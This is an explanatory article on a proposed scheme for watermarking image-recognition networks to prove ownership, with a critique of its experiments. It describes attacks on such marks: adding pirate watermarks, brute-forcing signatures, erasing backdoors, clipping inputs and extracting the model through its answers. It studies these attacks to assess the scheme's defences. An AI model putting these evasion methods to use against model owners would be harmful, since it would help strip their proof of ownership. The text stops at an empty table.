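# Piracy-resistant watermarks for deep neural networks: the proposal by Li, Wenger, Shan, Zhao and Zheng

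## What problem were these watermarks meant to solve?

*Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* is a paper about how to prove who owns a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition. Huiying Li, Emily Wenger, Shawn Shan, Ben Y. Zhao and Haitao Zheng wrote it at the University of Chicago, releasing the first version in October 2019 and the last in December 2020. They propose a model watermark, a hidden, testable property that the owner trains into the network and can later demonstrate as proof of ownership. Other researchers had already built model watermarks, but this one was meant to stop a thief from training a rival watermark into a stolen network and using it to claim ownership. Li and colleagues call this a piracy attack.

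Zheng, who also publishes as Heather Zheng, runs the SAND Lab (Systems, Algorithms, Networking and Data) with Zhao, according to the University of Chicago's profile *Heather Zheng*. When the project began, Li was a doctoral student of both, and Wenger was a student of Zhao.

### Why a company would mark a model

A neural network learns from examples. Training it to recognise photographs means running many labelled pictures through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The resulting file of weights can cost a great deal to make, and a company would want to recover that money. In the February 2020 version of the paper, Li, Wenger and colleagues cite a conversational model from Google with 2.6 billion weights that took 30 days to train on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

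The company can keep the model on its own machines and charge for answers, or it can license copies. If it hosts the model, outsiders can sometimes work out private information from the model's answers. Licensing gives the customer the model file. A copy of that file works as well as the original, and nothing in it shows who paid for the training. If a customer resells the model or passes it off as their own work, the company needs a way to convince a court or another third party that it trained the model.

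Earlier researchers had put such marks in two places. Some pushed the weights towards a secret statistical pattern during training. Li and colleagues object that anyone who knows the method can find and overwrite the pattern without knowing the secret. A related design adds "passport" layers, without which the model performs badly, and the owner proves ownership by producing the right passport weights. Its inventors showed that an attacker can work out another set of weights that also works. Since nothing ties either set to a person, the attacker can present theirs as the real passport.

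The alternative is to put the mark in the model's behaviour, usually with a backdoor, which is training that makes the model give a chosen label to any input carrying a fixed pattern. For example, the trainer of a model that reads traffic signs can add some pictures with a small white square in one corner, all labelled "speed limit" whatever sign they show. The finished model reads ordinary signs correctly but labels any sign with the white square "speed limit". An attacker could use this for sabotage, but it can also serve as an owner's signature, since someone who did not train the model would be unlikely to know about the square, and the owner can demonstrate the effect just by giving the model pictures.

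Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, used backdoors in this way. Adi and colleagues (2018) used a slightly different method, teaching the model arbitrary labels for a set of abstract images known only to the owner. Before training, the owner also makes cryptographic commitments to the images and labels. These are sealed records that the owner can open later but cannot alter. In a dispute, the owner opens some of these records and shows that the model gives the recorded labels.

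Li, Shan, Zhao and Zheng knew the weakness of backdoor watermarks well because they had helped create Neural Cleanse, a 2019 tool for finding and removing backdoors. Such a tool can remove an owner's backdoor as readily as a saboteur's. Li and colleagues add that Zhang's design has no verifiable link between the pattern and the owner's identity, so anyone who discovers the pattern can claim to have put it there.

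### How the proposal changed between versions

Li, Wenger (then publishing as Emily Willson), Zheng and Zhao titled the first version of the paper, dated 2 October 2019, *Persistent and Unforgeable Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*. They adopted the present title in the second version, dated 19 February 2020, and Shan joined as an author in the third, dated 2 December 2020.

The design changed along with the title. Four weeks after the first version appeared, Li and Wenger presented it at Stanford, and the abstract of their talk (2019) lists two new training techniques. One uses out-of-bound values, which are pixel values far outside the range of a real image. The other, null embedding, trains the model so that a given pattern does not change its correct answers. The authors combined the two techniques into what they called "wonder filters", which write a string of bits derived from the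 owner's private key into the model during its initial training.

In the later versions, null embedding is the main technique and the extreme pixel values are part of it. The bits still come from the owner's cryptographic key. The paper's claims have changed more than its mechanism. The Stanford abstract mentions "analytical proofs of key properties" alongside experiments, whereas the final version's abstract mentions only showing the properties empirically. Piracy resistance here is therefore best treated as an experimental finding about particular models and attacks, not as a cryptographic guarantee.

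The paper does not seem to have passed peer review. The computer-science bibliography dblp, which lists Zheng's publications into 2025, has the watermark work only as a 2019 preprint under its first title. It lists much of the lab's other work from those years as conference papers. Wenger's present group, the Argus Lab, leaves the paper off its publication list, though that list is incomplete. The final version still describes the code release as planned. A TensorFlow implementation on GitHub, *piracy resistant watermarks*, credits all five with the method, but it is hosted on an account that carries none of their names and offers only one simple example. Most of what follows therefore rests on the authors' own measurements, and later work by other groups matters more than it would for a peer-reviewed paper.

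### The attacker the authors had in mind

In the scenario behind the design, an owner spends heavily on data and computing to train a model, embeds a watermark during training, and then licenses or shares the model. Someone who receives a copy wants to claim it as their own, or at least to undermine the owner's claim.

Li and colleagues give this attacker three possible goals. In corruption, the attacker damages or removes the owner's watermark until it no longer passes the test, so the owner can no longer use it to prove ownership. In piracy, the attacker leaves the owner's watermark intact and trains a second one, the pirate watermark, into the same model. Both watermarks then pass, and the test cannot show which person is the true owner. In takeover, the attacker does both, replacing the original with the pirate watermark so that only the attacker can show a working watermark.

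Piracy is the least obvious of the three, because the owner technically loses nothing. But if two parties each have a working watermark in the same model, neither watermark proves ownership unless a dated record shows which came first. Li et al. want the model itself to prevent a second watermark, and they list this as one of three properties a watermark needs, along with a verifiable link to the owner and persistence against removal.

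The final version also makes three assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. One is that the attacker knows how the watermarking method works. The February 2020 version states only the other two. The added assumption makes the defender's task harder, because the procedure is public and the secret has to lie in the owner's key. Under this assumption, the new design must also meet the standard by which Li and colleagues had faulted older watermarks embedded in the weights.

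The attacker is also unwilling to sacrifice accuracy. An attack that leaves the model much less accurate counts as a failure, because nobody would want the resulting model. Much of the later argument depends on this, so Li et al. can count a model as protected even when an attacker can train a pirate watermark into it, provided that doing so severely reduces the model's normal accuracy (the share of ordinary, unmarked inputs it classifies correctly).

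Finally, the attacker has limited training data and computing power. Someone with as much data as the owner could train their own model instead of stealing one, and past some level of spending, any attack costs more than starting from scratch. The stated goal is to make an attack so expensive that buying a licence is the better deal. This reasoning fits a customer who wants a free model better than a rich competitor who wants to tie the owner up in a legal dispute and may not care much about the price of a training run.

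### Piracy against earlier watermarks

Earlier work had shown that an attacker could write new watermarks over those embedded directly in a network's weights, often damaging the originals. To test whether behavioural watermarks resisted attack better, Li and colleagues rebuilt the designs of Adi and Zhang and attacked them on four image tasks: handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), faces, traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10).

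The attacker in these tests had the watermarked model and 5,000 of the original training images. That is a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is fairly generous for a thief but far less than the owner had. The attacker picks a new set of trigger images or a new backdoor pattern and continues training the stolen model on examples of it. This takes no special technique, since further training of a finished model is routine and is called fine-tuning when the purpose is to adjust or improve it. Li and colleagues measured normal accuracy and the accuracy of the owner's mark before and after the attack, and the accuracy of the pirate's mark after it.

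The attacks were short. Faces needed a single epoch, meaning one pass through the training data, under either design. Most of the others took 10, and the longest, on traffic signs with Adi's design, took 25. The February 2020 version gives these results:

| Design attacked | Task | Normal accuracy, before and after | Owner's mark, before and after | Pirate mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | Digits | 98.4% → 97.2% | 100% → 49% | 98% |
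| Adi and colleagues | Faces | 98.7% → 95.5% | 100% → 53% | 98% |
| Adi and colleagues | Traffic signs | 98.2% → 97.6% | 100% → 73% | 98% |
| Adi and colleagues | Objects | 83.7% → 83.7% | 100% → 99% | 98% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Digits | 98.7% → 98.4% | 99.8% → 78% | 99.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Faces | 98.1% → 98.1% | 96% → 28% | 98% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Traffic signs | 97.7% → 97.7% | 100% → 100% | 100% |
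| Zhang and colleagues | Objects | 86.1% → 85.3% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 98.6% |

The pirate mark was successfully embedded in all eight cases. Normal accuracy fell by 3.2 points on faces with Adi's design and by at most 1.2 points in the other seven cases. The effect on the owner's mark varied much more. On objects, both marks worked almost perfectly after the attack under either design, which is piracy without removal of the owner's mark. On faces with Zhang's design, the owner's mark fell to 28% while the pirate's was at 98%, which is close to a takeover even though the attacker had not tried to remove anything.

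Adi and colleagues had foreseen piracy. They assumed that the pirate would train the new mark for as many epochs as the owner had trained the original, and they proposed fine-tuning the disputed model as an extra check to see which mark held up better. They reported that the original did, so a judge could use fine-tuning as a tie-breaker.

The Chicago group repeated this test, giving both marks the same number of epochs and then fine-tuning for 10 epochs, and got the opposite result. In the February 2020 version, the pirate's mark stayed at 96% or above on all four tasks, while the owner's dropped to between 37 and 80%. A judge who applied the tie-breaker to those models would award them to the thief. Because the two groups disagree about which mark survives fine-tuning better, the tie-breaker is a poor basis for a court's decision, whichever group ran the test better.

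### Why a second mark is so easy to add

Li and colleagues trace these problems to a property that also makes neural networks useful, which is that they can be trained further. Anyone who holds the weights can continue training to improve accuracy, add a category or adapt the model to a new job, and the model usually keeps most of what it had learned. Watermark designers had used this property to add extra rules, such as "white square means speed limit", that barely affect how the model classifies ordinary pictures. The owner gets a signature with almost no loss of accuracy.

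If the first watermark can be added without disturbing the model's main task, a pirate can add a second just as easily by the same procedure. The eight attacks fit this explanation well, though they do not prove that every behavioural watermark must fail in the same way. The final version of the paper describes piracy resistance as "fundamentally at odds" with adding watermarks through incremental training, which means further training of an existing model.

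Marking the model earlier would not solve the problem. An owner could train a set of secret images into the network from the first epoch, but a thief could still add another set later if the rules for the secret images remained independent of the rules for ordinary pictures. Li and colleagues attributed the problem to this independence. They therefore wanted a watermark that shapes how the network learns its main task, so that forcing in a different watermark later would break the network's ability to classify ordinary images.

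## How does the watermark work?

For null embedding, Li and colleagues train the network to give the right answer even when a picture contains a small block of extreme pixel values. They pair this with true embedding, which trains the network to give one fixed answer whenever a picture contains the same block with its values reversed. Using both from the start of training gives a dual embedding.

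### Null embedding

The watermark pattern is a square grid of bits, for example six by six. The owner applies it to a picture by overwriting the pixels under the grid. A pixel under a 1 becomes +λ and a pixel under a 0 becomes −λ, with λ set to 2,000. The picture's original pixel values range only from 0 (black) to 1 (white) after the usual rescaling.

Write f for the model, x for a picture, y for its correct label and p for the pattern at its chosen position. Let x ⊕ p be the picture with the pattern applied. Null embedding trains the model so that, for ordinary pictures,

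f(x ⊕ p) = y

The model must still classify a handwritten 7 as a 7 when the block is placed on it. If the block covers part of the 7, the model has to classify it from the part that is still visible.

This is difficult because each unit in the first layer of a network multiplies pixel values by weights and adds up the results. With a weight of 0.05, a white pixel adds 0.05 to the sum, while a pixel at +2,000 adds 100. The block therefore overwhelms the rest of the image in a network that wasn't trained with it. Training has to find weights that give the right answers despite this particular arrangement of huge positive and negative values. Image networks usually apply the same small sets of weights across the whole picture, so the weights that handle the block also detect strokes and edges.

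Li and colleagues think this ties the watermark to normal accuracy. The pattern limits which weights training can settle on, and the model learns its main task within those limits. *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking* (Altınay, İşler and Erkin, 2025) restates the design and describes the effect as a reduction in the model's "learning space". To add a different pattern later, a pirate has to make the finished network handle a new set of huge values, which means changing the weights it uses to process ordinary pictures. Removing the owner's pattern should do similar damage.

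The explanation is a plausible hypothesis that Li and colleagues support with experiments but do not prove. When they tried to train new patterns into finished models, normal accuracy fell sharply.

### True embedding and the training loss

Null embedding alone is a poor test of ownership. An examiner could apply the pattern to some pictures and check that the model still classifies them correctly, but an unmarked model might also pass if that part of the picture has little influence on its answers. Handwritten digits seem especially prone to this because the strokes sit in the middle and the margins are blank. Unmarked digit models scored 95% on the null test in experiments by Altınay and colleagues, although they consider null embedding sufficient. *Improving Classification Accuracy in Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking*, Altınay's poster on the same project, describes inserting the extreme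 values before rescaling, so they may have been much weaker than in the original design when they reached the model.

Li and colleagues added true embedding to deal with such false positives. Let p′ be the pattern with every +λ and −λ swapped, and let t be a target label. The model must then satisfy

f(x ⊕ p′) = t

whatever the picture shows. This is a backdoor of the kind that Zhang and colleagues used, with extreme pixel values in place of a white square.

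The true test would not be enough on its own either. An extreme block can make an unmarked network give the same answer to every input, and with ten labels, that answer has roughly a one in ten chance of being the owner's. Requiring both tests is much stricter, because the block must leave the answers unchanged in one test and, when inverted, completely determine them in the other. Ordinary training is not expected to produce that behaviour.

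A network can learn both behaviours because reversing the block flips the sign of its contribution to each first-layer sum. Units in most image networks output zero when their sum is negative. Training can therefore find weights for which the block makes certain units output zero and the reversed block makes them produce very large outputs.

The owner trains for both requirements at the same time as the main task. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are, and here the loss for each picture has three terms:

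ℓ(f(x), y) + α · ℓ(f(x ⊕ p), y) + β · ℓ(f(x ⊕ p′), t)

The function ℓ gives the penalty for an answer that differs from the intended label. The first term is ordinary training, the second is null embedding and the third is true embedding. The weights α and β set how much the two embeddings count relative to the main task. If both are zero, training produces an unmarked model. Very high weights would produce a strong watermark, but the model might classify ordinary images badly.

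An owner can get much the same effect by marking only some of the pictures. Altınay and colleagues applied the null pattern to copies of a random tenth of the training pictures and added them to the originals, which increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 to 55,000 pictures. That corresponds to an α of about 0.1. They report that Li and colleagues marked half of the pictures for the digit task, but that they found no benefit in marking that many.

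### From a private key to a verified mark

Suppose a company wants to mark a model that recognizes handwritten digits in 28×28-pixel pictures. The company first writes a short string containing its identity and the current date and time, then signs the string with its private key. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of the private key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key.

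Next, the company passes the signature through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed size. Remainders of hashes supply every part of the watermark. For a block n pixels wide on a picture of height h and width w:

- The bit pattern is the hash modulo 2^(n²), meaning the remainder after division by that number. With n = 6 this gives 36 binary digits, one for each cell of the grid.
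- The row is the hash modulo (h − n) and the column is the hash modulo (w − n). For the digit pictures, both divisors are 22. If the hash were 1,000,003, for instance, the row would be 15.
- The target label is the hash modulo the number of labels, which is 10 here.

Each of these needs its own hash of the signature. Altınay and colleagues' pseudocode computes the row and column from the same hash, so they would always be equal on a square picture.

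The company's signature thus determines its pattern, so the company never chooses it. This ties the pattern to its owner, a link that Li and colleagues found missing from Zhang's design. A thief who discovers the block inside a model cannot claim it just by signing it, but would need their own signature that happens to hash to the same block, position and label.

The company then trains the model from scratch with the three-term loss. It cannot add the mark to a model it has already trained, because the obstacle meant to stop pirates from doing so also applies to the owner. A company that already has a valuable unmarked model would have to pay to train it again.

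In a dispute, the company gives a trusted authority its string, signature and public key. The authority checks that the signature is valid, which shows that the holder of the private key signed that string. It repeats the hashing to rebuild the pattern, position and target label. It then applies the pattern to a set of test pictures and counts how often the model gives the correct labels. It also applies the reversed pattern and counts how often the model gives the target label. The lower of the two scores is the watermark accuracy, which must exceed a threshold that Li and colleagues set at 80%.

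This procedure links the model to a key, but the authority also needs to know whose key it is. That usually requires a certificate from someone the authority trusts. The date in the string is only as reliable as the clock that supplied it.

### How many different watermarks are there?

Li and colleagues rely on the strength of the hash function, naming SHA-256, to stop an attacker from producing a signature that leads to someone else's watermark. SHA-256 outputs 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. However, the watermark does not contain all 256 bits. The remainders discard most of them, so an attacker only has to match what is left. The formulas give the number of possibilities directly:

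| | Digit pictures | Activity data |
|---|---|---|
| Size of input | 28×28 | 80×3 |
| Size of block | 6×6 | 3×3 |
| Bit patterns | 2^36, about 69 billion | 2^9 = 512 |
| Positions | 22×22 = 484 | 77×1 = 77 |
| Labels | 10 | 6 |
| Possible watermarks | about 3.3×10^14, or 2^48 | about 237,000 |

The activity data comes from a task in which the model uses motion sensor readings to recognise what a person is doing. Each input has 80 readings along three axes.

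An accidental match on the digit model is extremely unlikely, because a stranger's signature would produce the owner's watermark only about once in 330 trillion cases. A deliberate search is more realistic, because an attacker who knows the owner's pattern can keep changing the string and signing it again until the hashes match. If one processor core can make and check 100,000 signatures a second, the search would take about 105 years on one core, or about 38 days on 1,000 cores. That is expensive, but a large company could easily afford it, whereas no one has the resources to match a full SHA-256 output.

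The search might be even shorter, since the authority requires only scores above 80%, not a perfect match. If the model also accepted any pattern that differed from the owner's in one or two bits, each watermark would have 667 acceptable versions, and the search would take about two months on a single core. Whether those patterns pass depends on the trained model, so someone would have to measure it.

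An attacker who succeeded would not need to retrain the stolen model, because the owner's watermark would pass the test under the attacker's signature, with no loss of normal accuracy. Null embedding does not prevent this, because it only makes a different pattern hard to train into the model.

By the authors' own economic standard, a search that takes 38 days on 1,000 cores is far too expensive for a digit reader. But the computation it needs depends only on the size of the block, the input and the set of labels, so it would be the same for a model that was a hundred times more expensive to train.

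On the activity data, there are so few possible watermarks that an attacker can defeat the scheme. An attacker who has the model can learn the owner's pattern without a leak, by trying all 39,424 combinations of bits and position on a handful of inputs and keeping those that pass both tests. At the rate assumed above, finding a signature that leads to the same watermark would then take two or three seconds. The chance of an accidental match in any one dispute is still only about one in 237,000.

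The printed position formula also fails on this data. The block and the input are both three readings wide, so the formula takes a remainder after division by zero, which is undefined. The divisor should be w − n + 1, because the block fits in exactly one place across the width. The code that Li and colleagues ran on this task presumably handled the case differently. The same error is harmless on the digit pictures, where a 6×6 block fits in 23 positions along each side and the formula uses only 22 of them.

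A larger block would solve the problem for the digit images. An 8×8 block gives about 2^76 possible watermarks, which would be too many to search, and covers 8% of the picture instead of 5%. The activity data has no room for a larger square, so the owner would need a long rectangle or several blocks.

### What happens when the pattern leaks

A dispute exposes the watermark, although the private key stays secret throughout. Altınay and colleagues point out that anyone with the signature and access to the hashing procedure can generate the marked test pictures. If the authority leaks the signature or a court publishes it, every holder of a stolen copy learns exactly which pixels to attack.

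Such a thief can apply the reversed pattern to some pictures and continue training the model to give them a different label. This can spoil the true embedding, which is enough to invalidate the watermark because both scores must be above the threshold. Even after winning the first dispute, the owner may be unable to prove ownership of the next copy.

Li and colleagues reply that the owner can embed several watermarks and reveal only one in a dispute. If a thief then removes the revealed mark by further training, the others remain, and the owner can use one of those next time. This is a reasonable defence, but each public dispute uses up a mark, and the owner has to decide how many to embed before training and cannot add more to copies that customers already have.

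An owner can train several patterns into a model from the start, so some sets of weights must handle all of them and still classify ordinary images well. A pirate's additional pattern therefore need not conflict with the main task. Piracy resistance must depend on how hard it is to reach such weights from the finished model with limited data and computing power. A pirate with more of either, or with a better training method, might succeed.

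### Why the test needs raw access

Altınay and colleagues favour black-box verification, in which the owner checks for a watermark by sending queries to the model, without seeing its weights. With null embedding, this works only if a query can contain the values +2,000 and −2,000. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which rescaling turns into a number between 0 and 1, so no picture saved in such a file can contain the watermark.

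The owner therefore cannot run the test from outside if a thief puts the stolen model behind a website that accepts uploaded photographs or a phone app that takes its input from the camera. Zhang's white square does not have this problem, since anyone can paint one on a photograph and upload it.

An authority that holds the model file can bypass the image format and feed the extreme values straight into the network. This suits the licensing disputes that Li and colleagues had in mind, provided a court can make the accused hand over the file. But the owner will usually want some evidence before going to court, and the extreme values rule out a quiet check of a suspicious service.

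A thief could also add a step that limits every input value to the range from 0 to 1. This would leave ordinary pictures unchanged but turn the watermark into a plain black-and-white block, which the owner never trained the model to handle. An examiner with the full file could find and remove this step, so the test depends on access to the network's real input, not just to the interface the thief provides.

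## How well did it hold up in the authors' own tests?

*Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* reports experiments on six tasks. Four are the image tasks on which the authors had attacked the older designs: handwritten digits, faces, traffic signs and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The other two are speech recognition and the motion-sensor activity task. Li and colleagues had all the model files, so they could feed the extreme values directly into the networks.

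### What the watermark cost the owner

The networks were small. Altınay rebuilt two of them from the original specifications and trained both on a laptop with a modest graphics card. He describes the digit network as having two convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights across the whole picture, and two dense layers, which connect every unit to every unit in the layer before. The CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional and three dense layers. By contrast, Li and colleagues' own example of expensive training was a language model that needed 2,048 processor cores for a month.

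Watermarking lowered normal accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on average. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 87.6% to 85.6%, which means the model made about a sixth more mistakes than it would have without the watermark. Losses on the other five tasks averaged about a third of a point. Altınay's version, which used null embedding alone and marked fewer pictures, lost about half a point on CIFAR-10.

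Marking also makes training slower. The three-part loss needs the network's output for three versions of each picture, so if the owner marks every picture, one pass through the data takes up to three times as much computation. Marking one picture in ten for each of the two embeddings would add only about a fifth. Even that matters for a model that is expensive to train, but the extra computation is needed only once.

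### Attempts to add a pirate watermark

For each task, Li and colleagues trained ten watermarked models and tried to add 50 different pirate watermarks to each, making 500 attempts per task and 3,000 in all. The attacker used the same dual embedding as the owner but started from the finished model.

The attack cut average normal accuracy from between 87 and 99% across the tasks to between 11 and 36%. On a task with ten labels, 11% is hardly better than guessing. (The 87% does not exactly match the 85.6% reported for marked CIFAR-10 models in the accuracy comparison.) The average pirate watermark accuracy was between 5 and 28%, far below the 80% needed to pass. When the same group attacked the older designs, normal accuracy never fell by more than 3.2 points and every pirate mark worked.

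The pirate scores are low partly because the model is damaged. Half of the watermark test checks whether the model classifies pictures correctly with the pattern on them, and a model that gets most ordinary pictures wrong will rarely do so. The main finding is therefore the fall in normal accuracy, which the authors' explanation predicts.

Li and colleagues ran the attack for 100 epochs to check whether the attacker had stopped too early. They also tried a lower learning rate, which makes the weights move less at each step, in case the training had been too aggressive. Smaller steps might let the network learn a new pattern without losing what it had already learned. Li and colleagues report that neither change made piracy work.

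They also found that piracy on the digit task took about ten times as much computation as training a new model from scratch. This is a success by their own standard, though it might not deter a rich competitor who wants to tie the owner up in court. The digit task was the easiest of the six, and the ratio may not be similar for larger networks.

### Errors in the detailed piracy results

The averages do not show how often a pirate succeeded. A thief needs only one working watermark and can keep trying new signatures, so the important figure is the share of attempts that produced a passing watermark in a usable model. Li and colleagues do not report that share. They give averages and standard deviations in an appendix table, which has several problems.

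The table splits each watermark score into its null and true parts, but the two labels appear to be swapped compared with the table in the main text. In the column labelled "true", the pirate's averages are identical to the owner's in all six rows. This looks like a copying mistake, because the averages for two different watermarks are very unlikely to match to the decimal place six times.

At least one number in the speech results must be wrong. Watermark accuracy is the lower of the accuracies of the watermark's two parts, so its average cannot be higher than the average for either part. Yet the table lists an average of 27.8% for the pirate watermark on speech, while one of its parts averages 23.9%.

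The standard deviations are also very large. For speech, the pirate's score is 27.8 ± 38.9. Suppose that every attempt had failed, so that all the scores lay between 0 and 80%. The standard deviation would be greatest if every score were either exactly 0 or exactly 80, and with an average of 27.8 it would then be

√(27.8 × (80 − 27.8)) ≈ 38.1

The printed figure is higher, so some scores must have been above 80%. The same is true of traffic signs, where the maximum would be 22.6 and the table gives 24.0. If the figures are right and cover all 500 attempts, the same arithmetic shows that at least about 3% of pirate watermarks, or about 15 attempts, passed on each of these two tasks.

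A 3% success rate would matter a great deal, because a thief who tried 50 signatures would have a better than three in four chance of getting at least one watermark to pass. The resulting model would probably also classify ordinary pictures fairly well, since it must classify at least 80% of the marked pictures correctly to pass.

The table can't establish whether any of the 3,000 piracy attempts succeeded. The calculation suggests that 3% did, but the table has known mistakes, and a misprinted standard deviation would explain that figure. The results do show that a typical attempt ruins the model. Finding out whether a persistent thief would eventually succeed would take the individual scores or new experiments.

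### How much room does the 80% threshold leave?

An owner also needs the genuine watermark to pass reliably. On CIFAR-10 it scored 84.1%, only 4.1 points above the threshold.

The margin is thin because normal accuracy limits the null score. The null test uses ordinary pictures with a block covering part of each one, and a model will not usually classify these better than the same pictures uncovered. So a model with a normal accuracy of 85.6% can be expected to score at most about 85.6% on the null test, however well the owner embedded the pattern. But Altınay reports a null score of 96.7% on CIFAR-10 for a model with a normal accuracy of 82.4%, which suggests that Altınay tested the watermark on pictures from the training set, which the model classified almost perfectly. An authority using new pictures would see a lower score.

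The number of test pictures matters because the margin is so narrow. If a model has a true null score of 84.1% and the authority tests it on only 100 pictures, the genuine owner would score below 80% by chance roughly one time in nine. With 1,000 pictures, this would almost never happen.

A thief could also exploit the threshold without finding or removing the watermark. Making the CIFAR-10 model about five points less accurate on all pictures would probably push the null score below 80%, and some customers would accept that loss of accuracy in a free model.

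The fixed threshold doesn't work on harder tasks. ResNet-50, a standard network for sorting photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, gets about 76% right, so it would fail the test even if it were perfectly watermarked. The obvious remedy is to set the null threshold relative to the model's normal accuracy, for example at 95% of it, and to keep a separate threshold for the true test. That would also deal with a thief who deliberately makes the model slightly worse. But any lower threshold makes it easier for a false claim to pass, so someone would have to measure the false-positive rate again.

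Li and colleagues measured that rate for the 80% threshold by trying 1,000 random watermarks on each task, and none passed. When none of 1,000 independent trials succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%.

This is enough to rule out most accidental matches, but it is much less reassuring against someone who searches for a match on purpose. If one random watermark in 10,000 passed, a test of 1,000 would miss the problem about nine times out of ten. A thief with the model file could still generate signatures until one worked, which would take about 10,000 tries on average. Checking each one on 50 pictures would take half a million classifications, which is quick for networks of this size. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the authors would have had to test about 30,000 random watermarks without a single pass, which is feasible for small models.

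How much each half of the test contributes to rejecting false claims probably depends on the task. Altınay's unmarked CIFAR-10 models scored only 12% on the null test, while the unmarked digit models scored 95%. The null test alone would therefore reject almost any false claim on CIFAR-10, but on digits most rejections may depend on the true test.

### Attempts to remove the watermark

Li and colleagues next took the side of a thief who only wants to get rid of the owner's mark. They tried five methods:

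- Fine-tuning on ordinary examples may gradually weaken the mark.
- Pruning deletes the parts of the network that contribute least. Companies routinely do this to make models smaller and faster, so a watermark has to survive it even when nobody is attacking.
- Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give one particular label to every picture. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor, and further training can remove it.
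- ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) forces individual units in the network to produce high outputs. It looks for units that push the model towards one label whatever the input shows.
- Fine-pruning deletes units that are inactive on ordinary inputs, since a backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage.

The authors report that the watermark withstood all five tests. For null embedding, this fits the theory well. If the weights that handle the pattern also recognise ordinary pictures, a thief cannot delete them without making the model worse.

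The theory explains less about true embedding, which is an ordinary backdoor apart from its extreme pixel values. Some units might respond strongly to the reversed block and do little else, and ABS and fine-pruning target such units. A thief who destroys the true embedding doesn't need to remove the null embedding, which is better protected.

Neural Cleanse also normally searches for patches made of valid pixel values. Such a patch cannot reproduce a block of +2,000 and −2,000, so the standard tool may miss the watermark because it searches the wrong range. The paper's threat model assumes a thief who knows how the watermark works, and that thief would widen the search. A test against the standard tool is therefore weaker evidence than a test against one adapted to extreme values.

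The group also tested transfer learning, in which someone adapts a finished model to a related job, usually by keeping the early layers and retraining the later ones. This is a normal use for a paying customer, so the owner would want the watermark to survive it. Li and colleagues adapted a watermarked model from German traffic signs to American ones and report that the watermark survived.

German and American signs have a lot in common, so the network could probably reuse most of what it had learned. Adapting the model to less similar images, such as medical scans, would change more of the weights and be a harder test. If the new task uses different labels, the adapted model may also lack the target label determined by the owner's signature, and the authority then cannot run the true test in its original form. The parties would have to agree on which new label replaces it, or reattach the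 old final layers.

### Copying the model through its answers

Model extraction avoids the watermark instead of attacking it. The thief gives the original model many inputs, records its answers and trains a new network to reproduce them. Ordinary photographs never contain pixel values like +2,000, so the copy doesn't learn from the recorded answers how to handle the watermark.

Li and colleagues tried extracting a copy of the model using 100,000 ImageNet pictures that were not specific to the task. The copy reached a normal accuracy of 94.0%, compared with 96.1% for the original. In a separate run, they used 5,000 pictures suited to the task and aimed for 95% accuracy, which took about 9.5 times as much computation as training the original model. They argue that extraction is therefore not worthwhile for a thief, since training a model from scratch would take less computation.

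The argument holds only for a thief who already has the owner's training data, or something equally good. But the authors assume that the thief has limited data, and give this as the reason for stealing a model. To train from scratch, such a thief would first have to collect and label tens of thousands of examples. With extraction, the stolen model supplies the labels. The ImageNet run shows that the pictures do not have to come from the stolen model's field, and anyone can download ImageNet.

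The computation is also a minor obstacle at this scale. If a laptop can train the original network, it can do 9.5 times as much work in a few days at most. The argument that computation deters thieves is stronger for bigger models. At the same ratio, extracting the language model that took 30 days to train would occupy the same 2,048 cores for 285 days, which few thieves could afford. But the ratio comes from a small network and may not hold for a model thousands of times larger.

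The loss of accuracy supports the authors' case better. A fall from 96.1% to 94.0% means the copy makes about 50% more mistakes than the original, which some customers would notice, though others would not mind.

Extraction also lets the thief add a watermark. The design stops people from marking a finished model, but the copy starts as an untrained network, so the thief can embed a new dual watermark while training it. The copy would be slightly worse than the original and would carry the thief's mark instead of the owner's. This is close to what the authors call a takeover, and null embedding would protect the thief's mark as it was meant to protect the owner's.

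### The limits the authors acknowledge

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an owner has to embed the watermark while training the model from scratch. This rules out the common practice of downloading a network that someone else has already trained and adapting it to a new purpose. Giving each customer a different watermark is also expensive. A company that wanted to know which of its 20 licensees had leaked a copy would have to train the model 20 times.

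They also acknowledge that they did not test the design at the scale of ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures. Larger networks have more spare weights, so a pirate might be able to add a second pattern without disturbing the main task as much, but retraining them takes more computation, which favours the owner. The block would also need rethinking. A 6×6 block covers almost 5% of a digit picture but only 0.07% of a typical ImageNet input of 224×224 pixels, and the experiments don't show whether so small a block would still constrain what the network learns.

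## What have later studies found about the design and the need for it?

At least two groups outside Chicago have built their own versions of the watermark. One tried to erase it, and the other tried to reduce the accuracy that models lose when it is added. Neither tried to add a pirate watermark to a marked model, so the evidence for piracy resistance still comes from the original authors. Other researchers have questioned whether an owner needs that property, since a dated record could show which of two watermarks came first.

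### An attack that erased the watermark

In *Neural Dehydration* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues present a removal attack and test it on ten watermarks. One of these, which they call "Piracy", is the Chicago design, according to their reference list. The attacker has the model file but does not know what kind of watermark it contains. In outline, the attack uses the model to reconstruct inputs that resemble the marked ones, then trains the model to forget them.

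Lu and colleagues count a watermark as erased if its score falls into the range expected of an unmarked model and the attacked model keeps at least 90% of its normal accuracy. They set the limit for each watermark by testing 20 unmarked models. For the Chicago mark, it was between 17 and 28%, depending on the task. The table below converts their rescaled scores back into plain percentages. Before the attack, every model gave the target label to 100% of the marked pictures. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 labels.

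| Task | Attacker's data | Normal accuracy, before and after | Marked pictures still given the target label |
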